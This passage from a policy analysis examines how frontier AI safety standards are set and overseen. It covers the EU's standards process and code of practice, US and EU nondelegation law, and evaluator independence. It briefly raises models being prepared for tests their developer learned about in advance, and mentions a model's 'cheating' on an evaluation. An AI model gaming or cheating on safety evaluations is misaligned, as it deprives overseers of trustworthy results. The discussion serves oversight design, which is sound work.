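Their main example is the small drafting group of October 2025. They call the measure unprecedented and say that it would be exceptional interference if CEN-CENELEC acted under pressure from the Commission, but they couldn't establish that it did. In its reply to the Ombudsman, published after their research ended, the Commission said it had "urged" the two organizations to deal with the delay. This adds some support to the possibility of pressure, though the Commission didn't say it had asked for this particular solution.

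The warning is plausible, but there is little evidence of actual damage. Most of it is complaints from national bodies, including the American one, and press reports that trust between the European and international committees is declining. A system that never delivers its standards would also lose legitimacy, and Hennessy and Mügge don't compare that harm with the harm from intervention.

Secrecy may be a bigger threat. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that big technology companies dominate the AI committee and that the public can't see its minutes or its members' interests. The Commission replied that it doesn't know who the experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's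 names and employers.

The Commission cites an internal survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also argues that the people who will use the standards have knowledge that nobody else has. Both points are fair, but the membership count doesn't show who has time to write drafts. A large company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting. The EU funds four organizations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, with average annual grants between €366,000 and €1.65 million, but each must cover all European standards, not only those on AI.

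These groups have even less access internationally. CEN-CENELEC must let them join its committees, but some ISO and IEC committees have turned three of them away. About 20 of the international AI projects overlap with planned European standards. Text can therefore enter the European process from committees that the Commission doesn't supervise and that European workers' representatives may not be able to join.

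The EU's highest court has treated cited standards as part of EU law, but the Commission maintains that this doesn't apply to drafts and minutes. It says it would have to refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't satisfied, and in April 2026 she asked what legal powers the Commission had to require more openness. On 27 November she asked it to make the standard-setting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

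The Commission has given the AI committee considerable discretion without knowing who employs its members, which is basic evidence for judging whether they are biased. Publishing the members' employers would take little effort and wouldn't require the Commission to interfere in any technical decisions.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

None of the standards requested so far specifically covers frontier models. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It pointed developers to the code of practice instead.

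The Act sets broad duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office had to arrange for a code explaining how to meet these duties. It appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Work began in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and government. The experts published three drafts for comment, then the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

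The chapter on safety and security leaves much to developers. Each writes a framework that sets out levels of risk and explains which it considers acceptable. It must examine four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on it, and it normally needs an outside evaluation. This is close to the principles-first approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend, and it raises Cofone's concern about developers setting their own standards.

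Even the duties that sound administrative need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment, which requires developers to make particular people responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The report uses legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to turn these duties into a checklist. It came out 15 months after the code, which shows how much the experts left undecided.

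A developer can refuse to sign the code, but then it has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the law. The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August 2025. If they had found it inadequate, the 2024 Act would have let the Commission impose its own common rules. Parliament has no formal right to object to the code, although it can object to a harmonised standard.

Signing the code protects a company less than following a harmonised standard, because signing doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The AI Office could still find that a signatory broke the law. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

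The code has features of both ends of Hennessy and Mügge's scale, although they didn't study it. Developers join voluntarily, as they would under orchestration, but the legal duties are compulsory, and the Commission can punish a company that breaks them. The White House had no such power when it told American companies to agree on standards among themselves.

### Who signed and who objected

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

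Meta's complaint has some merit. A voluntary code can't add legal duties, but the AI Office will compare companies that haven't signed with those that have, so a measure that the Act doesn't mention could become the practical minimum for everyone. The code is useful for the same reason, since it gives the regulator something concrete to compare companies against. A developer that disagrees with the AI Office can challenge a formal decision in court.

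Other critics thought the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that developers could attend special workshops with the experts, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested when the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. The experts needed to learn from developers how their safeguards worked, but they could still have published a record of what each company asked for and which requests they accepted.

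Meta objected mainly to the code's new burdens, while civil society groups objected to its narrow list of dangers that every developer must examine. These complaints suggest where the code was strict and where it was lenient. They don't prove that it struck the right balance, since a code could demand too much paperwork and still be too weak on some risks.

### Changing which models the rules cover

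The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

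The Commission can change the threshold and add other measures, such as benchmarks, through a "delegated act", which amends details of a law without passing a new one. Parliament or the member states' governments normally have three months to block a change, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

The Commission can lower its threshold as well as raise it, unlike the official in charge of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. This gives the Commission more discretion, but elected bodies can stop a change before it takes effect. This design is better for a regulator that may need to tighten the rules quickly, although even a three-month wait could be long if a dangerous model were already on sale.

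### Speed, expertise and legitimacy

The code took about nine months to write, while CEN-CENELEC took more than three years to produce one standard that the Commission could cite. But the code was easier to write, because it consists of broad commitments for a few large developers. The standards committee has to write requirements that companies in many industries can follow and authorities can verify. If the code had needed to specify exactly which test result was acceptable, it would probably have been late too.

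A committee of engineers from many industries is well placed to describe how a hospital or a bank should manage an AI system. But frontier safety is a smaller field whose important methods are still changing, so specialists chosen for their knowledge have an advantage there. The experts who led the work on the code also didn't work for the developers, whereas company employees can help draft a harmonised standard. Neither group had special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. The code's most serious weakness is that it mostly leaves this decision to developers, subject to the AI Office's review.

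Harmonised standards have stronger formal checks on their legitimacy than the code does. National bodies decide on the text, and Parliament or a member state can challenge it after citation. But outsiders can't find out who shaped a particular requirement. The code's lead authors and all three drafts were public, but no elected body voted on the result. The AI Office chose the authors, helped to judge their work and now enforces the duties the code explains. A company or citizen who thinks the AI Office has misread the code has no independent regulator to turn to before going to court.

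For frontier models, the code was the better choice in 2025 because the science wasn't ready for detailed standards, and a long wait for them would have left the Act's duties vague. The Commission has since used the same method for AI-generated content. Independent experts drafted that code with input from hundreds of stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. The EU could improve the method without slowing it much by giving Parliament and member states the right to object to a code, as they can with a standard.

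If the Commission later requests harmonised standards for frontier models, it should start with matters that have become routine, such as the format of incident reports or how to document a test. A request that also covered acceptable risk would transfer that decision to a committee, and the Commission can't currently identify who employs the committee's members. A developer that followed the resulting standard would also gain a presumption of conformity, which the code doesn't provide.

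## Legal limits on delegating rules

Courts can strike down even a sensible grant of rule-making power. They rarely object to delegation itself, but mostly ask whether elected lawmakers made the basic policy choice and whether a public official could overrule whoever filled in the details. No court appears to have applied these tests to a frontier AI standards body, so the guidance comes from cases about telephone subsidies, coal, horseracing and toys.

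### Delegating to an American agency

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has let Congress leave details to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" that makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. Most statutes pass this test easily, and the Court has not struck one down on these grounds since 1935, as The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day* notes.

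The leading recent case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. Telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay. The challengers called this a tax with no limit. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* sets out the FCC's defence that the statute lists six principles, specifies who pays and identifies what the money is for. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, and Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected the argument that Congress also had to set a numerical cap.

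An AI statute could therefore probably let an agency set the numbers. But the Court still allows less discretion when the power is broader, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*. Congress would need to give more guidance to an agency that can halt every frontier model than to one that designs incident report forms, which needs little.

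The Court has since passed up a chance to tighten the test. On 22 June 2026 it refused to hear a challenge to a law on refrigerant gases, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. Another petition concerns Gregory Pheasant, who was criminally charged under an agency's rule for riding a dirt bike without a taillight on federal land. In October, the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* asked the Court to take his case and apply a stricter standard to crimes that agencies define. If the Court did so, AI rules backed by prison sentences would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than rules backed by fines.

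The lenient test may survive because the Court has found other ways to restrain agencies, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. In 2022 the Court used it to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old consumer protection law would probably lose for the same reason.

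The other limit is that judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. For 40 years, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended this in 2024. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and explained its choice. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to the factual and policy judgements an agency makes when using such discretion.

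If an AI law covers models that pose a "serious risk" without letting an agency define the term, a judge therefore has the final say on what counts as serious. Adding "as the agency determines by rule" lets the agency decide, and the judge reviews its reasons.

A pending Supreme Court case could affect the guidance that agencies issue about their own rules. On 13 October 2026, the Court heard *Beaird v. United States*, about whether judges must still defer to the official commentary on federal sentencing guidelines (Ghose, O'Connell and Eriksen (2026), *What's At Stake As Justices Rethink Sentencing Commentary*). Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that requiring deference would leave a large gap in *Loper Bright*, but his colleagues seemed less concerned (Buehler (2026), *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*). An AI regulator would probably explain its tests through similar commentary.

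### Delegating to a private body

American courts are stricter when the power goes to a private organization. In 1935 Congress let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would bind every other mine. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the rule-makers were private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they bound.

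Congress then changed the design so that boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission. Private bodies can still help write federal rules if they are subordinate to a federal agency in this way.

In a long dispute over horseracing, courts have disagreed about what "subordinate" means. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy choices.

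The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules, a provision it copied from the law on the SEC and FINRA. That satisfied the court on rule-making, but not on enforcement:

| The Authority's power | The FTC's control | Fifth Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
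|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules (2020 law) | Must approve any rule consistent with the statute | Unconstitutional | Ruled only on the amended law |
| Write rules (amended law) | Can change or cancel any rule | Constitutional | Constitutional |
| Investigate, fine and sue | Can review fines afterwards; has no direct role in lawsuits | Unconstitutional | Constitutional |

In the latest Fifth Circuit decision, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (11 June 2026), Judge Duncan wrote for the court that subpoenas, searches, fines and lawsuits are executive powers that a private body can't use without an agency's approval. Reviewing a fine afterwards was too late, he reasoned, because the investigation and punishment had already happened, and an owner who settled might never reach the FTC. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding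 drivers and write tickets, where everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law even though the mayor heard appeals.

The Sixth Circuit disagrees. In December 2025 it upheld the whole scheme for a second time because the FTC has final authority over both rules and enforcement (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). The court gave weight to the FTC's power to rewrite the enforcement rules. Three states petitioned the Supreme Court against the law again in June 2026 (Thornton's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go* (2026)). Until the justices settle the disagreement, an AI developer with operations in Texas could try to bring its challenge in the stricter court.

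FINRA has kept most of its powers so far. It tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked any expulsion before SEC review, but didn't decide whether FINRA's wider structure is constitutional (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review before an expulsion takes effect. A district court dismissed Alpine's remaining challenge in 2026 (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*).

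*Consumers' Research* also involved a private company, which calculates the figures that the FCC uses to set payments. The Court accepted this arrangement because the FCC can revise the figures and makes all the policy decisions, as Venable's *Enduring Delegations* (2025) explains. Under the FCC's rules, the figures take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the figures, but the Court relied on the agency's legal power to reject them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went further and doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating power to private parties.

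### The President's power to dismiss regulators

If private bodies must answer to an agency, it matters who controls the agency. From 1935 Congress could protect the heads of many commissions from dismissal without good cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies are executive, so the President must be able to dismiss the people who use them.

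The Court decided only the FTC's case, so Gadinis's account, in which every agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, describes a likely result rather than the ruling itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now appear legally weak. It also describes *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, in which the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which an AI regulator does not have.

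Congress can still shape how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, which could force a president's appointees to win over a member from the other party. But a president could now dismiss that member, and an agency without a quorum couldn't act. That might leave nobody able to tighten an AI safety standard during an emergency.

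Making the standards body private doesn't fully remove it from presidential control. The Fifth Circuit held that the horseracing authority's directors aren't federal officers, because the authority is a private corporation and the government doesn't appoint them. But a private body needs an agency to supervise it, and the President can probably dismiss that agency's leaders. If Congress instead created the body and let officials choose most of its board, courts would be more likely to treat it as part of the government and apply *Slaughter* directly.

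### European limits

EU law also limits how much power an institution can delegate. In the 1950s, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidize imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled for Meroni, holding that an institution could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could check against objective criteria. It couldn't delegate wide discretion, because the recipient would then be making policy.

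The Court relaxed the *Meroni* rule in 2014. EU lawmakers had given ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, the power to restrict short selling, in which traders bet that a price will fall. Britain, then a member state, argued that this broke the rule. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators hadn't adequately dealt with. It also had to consult other authorities, and its measures lasted at most three months unless it renewed them. ESMA still had to use judgement in deciding whether to act, but lawmakers had limited its discretion and courts could review its decisions. ESMA was also a public agency that lawmakers had created, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*.

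*Meroni* still applies. In June 2024 the Court considered the 2017 plan for Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank. The plan wiped out the bank's shareholders and transferred it to Banco Santander for one euro. A specialist EU board had written the plan, but the Court held that only the Commission's endorsement gave it legal effect. The power to make such discretionary choices had to stay with an institution that would take responsibility for them.

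The Commission itself can be given powers in two other ways. Delegated acts let it amend or supplement the non-essential parts of a law. Implementing acts let it set uniform conditions for applying a law, usually under the supervision of a committee of member states. The Commission cannot use either to decide a law's essential elements. In 2012 the Court annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because they gave guards coercive powers over people at sea, which was a political choice for lawmakers. The AI Act's computing threshold looks like a detail the Commission can change, but the level of risk of mass death that the public must accept might be an essential element that only lawmakers can decide, though no court has considered this.

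Harmonised standards fit awkwardly into this system, because private organizations write them and companies can choose whether to use them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that had cracked a youth centre's floors and ceilings. The Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the European standard for the stone, since a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court gave weight to the Commission's role in requesting and checking such standards.

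If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it, but standards organizations usually sell their texts and claim copyright in them. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal materials, and an Irish group asked the European Commission for four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public interest required their release. The ruling didn't decide whether standards lose their copyright.

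The Court hasn't directly decided whether the standards system as a whole violates *Meroni*. Critics argue that it does, because CEN-CENELEC makes many discretionary choices. Defenders reply that following a standard is voluntary and that the Commission reviews each one before citing it. The argument that a standard is voluntary gets weaker the more a company needs it to sell its product.

### Democratic choice and expertise

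Supporters of strict limits argue that voters gave lawmaking power only to Congress. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), an article in the Cato Institute's law review, argues that because this power was itself delegated, Congress can't pass it on without the voters' consent. Legislators who vote for a particular level of AI risk have to defend it at the next election, but if they vote only for "acceptable" risk, they can later blame the agency.

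Opponents of strict limits reply that elected legislators choose to delegate. In her dissent from the 2022 coal ruling, Justice Kagan argued that members of Congress are often aware that they know too little about a subject to regulate it well. The legal scholars Julian Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley found in 2021 that the first Congresses delegated broad powers with little guidance, which makes it harder to claim that the Constitution's authors opposed the practice. Strict limits would also have a strong effect in AI, because Congress would have to approve each new test and would usually leave the old one in force.

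*Slaughter* complicates both positions. The majority said that presidential control keeps agencies accountable to voters. But Congress gave many agencies their powers on the understanding that presidents couldn't fully control them. Gorsuch agreed with the result but noted that a president would probably veto any law that took those powers back, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to pass one. A legislature that fears a future president's influence over AI policy should put limits in the original statute, because it may not be able to add them later.

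American doctrine doesn't clearly separate the choice of acceptable risk, where the case for democratic control is strongest, from the choice of tests. Courts often ask only whether an official had the legal power to disagree with the standards body. That power is a weak safeguard if the official has no staff who could spot a bad test. Courts therefore protect what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, but largely ignore real authority, the effective control over decisions.

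### An agency that sets thresholds

This design is the safest of the three in an American court. It is most open to challenge where the statute's language is vague or outdated. Courts have accepted statutes that state a goal and list factors for the agency to weigh, and after *Consumers' Research*, Congress probably does not have to specify the numbers itself. Clear wording also protects the agency against challenges based on the major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright*.

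The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this advice on which companies it covers. The U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level he or she "determines is best calculated" to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk. A judge would probably read that as a grant of discretion and review only the Under Secretary's reasoning.

The bill's definition of acceptable risk is more open to legal challenge. It compares a model's anticipated benefits with its risks, but the bill doesn't define "benefit" or clearly let the Under Secretary define it. If the Under Secretary excluded a developer's profits, for instance, a judge could reject that reading without deferring to it. Congress could fix this by defining the term or expressly giving the Under Secretary the power to do so. The second option is legally sound but leaves more of the value judgement to the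 Under Secretary.

Nobody knows how courts would treat a threshold that stopped an entire industry from releasing new models. A court could uphold it as exactly what Congress asked for, or require much clearer permission from Congress. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties for disobeying an emergency order could also be challenged if the Supreme Court took up Pheasant's argument.

In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, and its AI Office isn't a separate body, so *Meroni* raises little difficulty. A new, independent EU agency with the same power would need limits like those on ESMA.

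### A licensed verifier that chooses its own methods

A private body that chooses a test isn't necessarily exercising government power. American securities law has relied since the 1930s on private auditors, who use a great deal of professional judgement. Private verification becomes legally risky when the verifier's conclusion binds the developer, or when the verifier can punish a developer that refuses to cooperate.

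The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this danger. The Under Secretary must approve a verifier's methods before granting a licence, and a verifier can't order a developer to do anything. This lets a developer ignore a critical report, but it also makes the system easier to defend in court. If Congress wanted verifiers' recommendations to be binding, the safest approach would be to require an official to approve each one before it took effect. The Fifth Circuit might reject a scheme in which officials reviewed a verifier's orders only after they took effect, and *Alpine* suggests that the D.C. Circuit would be uneasy with such a scheme if the penalty could put a company out of business.

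Methods that change after licensing raise a harder delegation question. The bill requires a verifier to explain how it will keep its methods up to date, but the July text doesn't clearly require approval for each new test. A developer could argue that the government had approved only a promise to choose tests later. Requiring verifiers to file major changes, and letting the Under Secretary reject them, would probably answer this objection.

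Compulsory access is also legally untested. Very large developers would have to let a verifier examine their systems, and the Fifth Circuit counted searches and subpoenas as executive powers. But the developer chooses the verifier, and only the government could penalize a refusal. That looks more like a compulsory financial audit than a search of a racing stable, though a court could disagree.

In Europe, a verifier that decided for itself how much catastrophic risk was acceptable would be much harder to defend under *Meroni* than one that checked models against fairly precise criteria, at least if an EU institution had granted the power.

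### An industry body whose standards become law automatically

Congress could require every frontier developer to follow "the current standards" of the Standards Authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning. Any change the Authority made to a test would then immediately change the law, without any official's approval. Of the three designs, this is the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because private parties would make rules that bind their competitors, as in *Carter Coal*.

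The horseracing case suggests that who sits on a standards body's board would matter. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the law unfairly put competitors in charge, because the challengers hadn't shown that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating them. If the three largest developers controlled an AI standards body's board, the same claim from Meta or a smaller rival might succeed.

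Courts distinguish between adopting a particular edition of a private standard and adopting whatever the private body writes next. Pennsylvania's law on injured workers required doctors to measure disability using the "most recent" edition of a guide by the American Medical Association, and a low score could limit a worker's benefits. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck this down because the legislature had let a private group rewrite the law whenever it published a new edition. Legislators named a specific edition in 2018, and the state's courts upheld the new law. Similarly, a federal rule that refers to a private standard covers only the edition that the agency approved.

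A fixed edition of an AI standard would quickly become outdated. The other accepted fix, from *Adkins*, is to have an agency approve each update, with the power to change it. The FTC has up to 60 days to act on a horseracing rule. With the same deadline, an AI body that revised its tests every three months could wait two months for approval of each version. Approval by default after 14 days, as with the FCC's figures, would be faster. But those figures are mostly arithmetic, and no court has said that an agency can approve a policy choice about catastrophic risk by not responding.

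Congress could also give private standards legal weight without making them compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would have developers explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices into their safety frameworks, but it names no particular standards body and leaves developers free to choose which practices to follow. A statute could also treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care. Keeping standards voluntary is easier to defend legally, but it also makes them easier for a careless developer to ignore.

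The EU doesn't adopt standards automatically, because the Commission decides whether to cite each one. In a 2022 case about measuring cigarette emissions, the Court of Justice held that when a law makes private standards compulsory, they bind the general public only if the EU's official journal publishes them, although they bind companies with access to the text either way. This publication requirement could conflict with Hassabis's plan for secret tests. A published standard could probably describe what a test measures and what result passes while the individual questions stay confidential, but no European court has decided how much of an AI test counts as law.

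## Keeping a standards body independent

Courts ask whether an official could overrule a standards body, but they rarely ask whom the body depends on. Even a body with a lawful charter and honest leaders can depend for money, staff and information on the companies it judges. Frontier AI fits well with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often get the regulation they want because a few companies with a lot at stake organize more easily than a public whose members each lose a little.

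Regulatory capture is hard to prove. In a 2014 book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that people diagnose it too readily. A lenient rule isn't enough evidence. A critic also has to show that the industry's efforts pushed policy away from the public interest. That proof usually comes years late, so a legislature does better to limit the dependence that makes capture possible. A standards or evaluation body can depend on developers for fees, staff, access to models and votes on its committees.

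### When a company pays its examiner

Credit rating agencies, which judge how safe bonds are, are a close comparison. Investors once paid them for ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone charged issuers, and the gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched.

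Nobody assigned those payment systems at random, so other differences between the agencies might explain part of the result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that avoids this problem.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules already stopped auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban any who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

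The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a reformed system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-test a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
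- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-tested some plants under the usual system, without warning their auditors. These auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They also favoured figures just below the limit, which would attract little attention. For airborne particles, the shares of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit were:

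| System | Auditors' reports | Independent re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Choosing better people can't explain the effect, because some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, where their incentives were different. This is a problem for anyone who would rely mainly on selecting trustworthy evaluators.

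About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the reformed system. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed plants' behaviour where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it issued a closure warning or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

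Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomized. They warn that the effect might fade over time if the re-testers began colluding with the auditors.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

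Random assignment would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient verifier, even in a market with only three verifiers. But a verifier needs months to understand a developer's systems, so frequent reassignment would waste much of its work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors face this problem.

ARI's blueprint for private verification adapts the idea to a small market. Once there were enough qualified verifiers, a developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their reports would trigger a review. This works with few developers because both reports cover the same company.

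Under the blueprint, developers' fees would also go through a fund run by the regulator, and no single developer could provide more than a set share of a verifier's revenue. This cap can't be very strict. A verifier that earns all its revenue equally from five developers gets 20% from each, so a 10% cap would force it to find other work or close.

Random re-tests are also much less likely to catch false reporting when there are few reports to check. If an auditor falsifies 20 readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-test, the chance of escaping every check is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. For a verifier that files two misleading reports a year, the chance is 0.8², or 64%. A regulator would therefore have to check most of the reports on frontier models, which is affordable because there are so few.

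An AI re-test can prove less. An inspector can repeat a test on the same version of the model to find out whether the verifier ran it properly, but not whether it was the right test. Honest evaluators may also disagree, as they could over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Paying verifiers to match the inspector could therefore push them all towards the same conventional methods.

The Gujarat result also depended on a regulator that punished serious violations. The FRONTIER Act gives nobody clear power to enforce a verifier's recommendations, so better incentives for verifiers might produce more honest reports without making the models much safer.

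Reputation might help, since an evaluator with only a few possible clients can't easily hide a bad report. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but they say recent American experience shows those incentives aren't enough without oversight.

### A compulsory levy

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those companies fund the board through a compulsory levy based largely on their market value, and the SEC approves the board's budget. An auditor generally can't approve a company's accounts without first checking that the company has paid its share, so companies that dislike the board can't cut off its funding.

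The levy funds only the inspectors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which is the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. An AI statute could use a levy to fund both the regulator and the verifiers.

Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter separation, in which developers could pay for shared testing equipment but only money from outside the industry would fund the writing of safety specifications. A compulsory levy addresses part of their concern, because companies couldn't bargain by threatening to withhold money. The main remaining danger is that developers would lobby to keep the levy small. Funding the body through taxes instead would avoid that link to the industry but leave the body dependent on whoever controls the government's budget.

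### Staff who come from developers and return to them

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts inflated their ratings of future employers. But the prospect of a new job can also make an official stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that, among 336 SEC lawyers, the prospect of private work generally went with tougher enforcement, probably because the lawyers wanted to show their skill. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington.

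The usual control on moves between overseers and the companies they oversee is a cooling-off period. American law, for example, bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced four outside assessors in November 2026, includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. ARI would restrict moves between developers and examiners, both private and government, and would rotate examination teams.

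These rules are expensive in a field with so few experts. If an evaluator earns $200,000 and could earn $600,000 at a developer, a two-year ban on working there costs that person $800,000. Unless the standards body raises its pay, many of the best candidates won't join. Nguyen and colleagues suggest stable careers, and scholarships in return for public service, so that people don't treat evaluation as a step toward a job at a developer.

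Cooling-off rules also fail when employees take confidential information with them. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG employees then improved the paperwork for those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams. A developer that learned which secret tests its model would face could likewise prepare the model for those tests.

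### Access at the developer's pleasure

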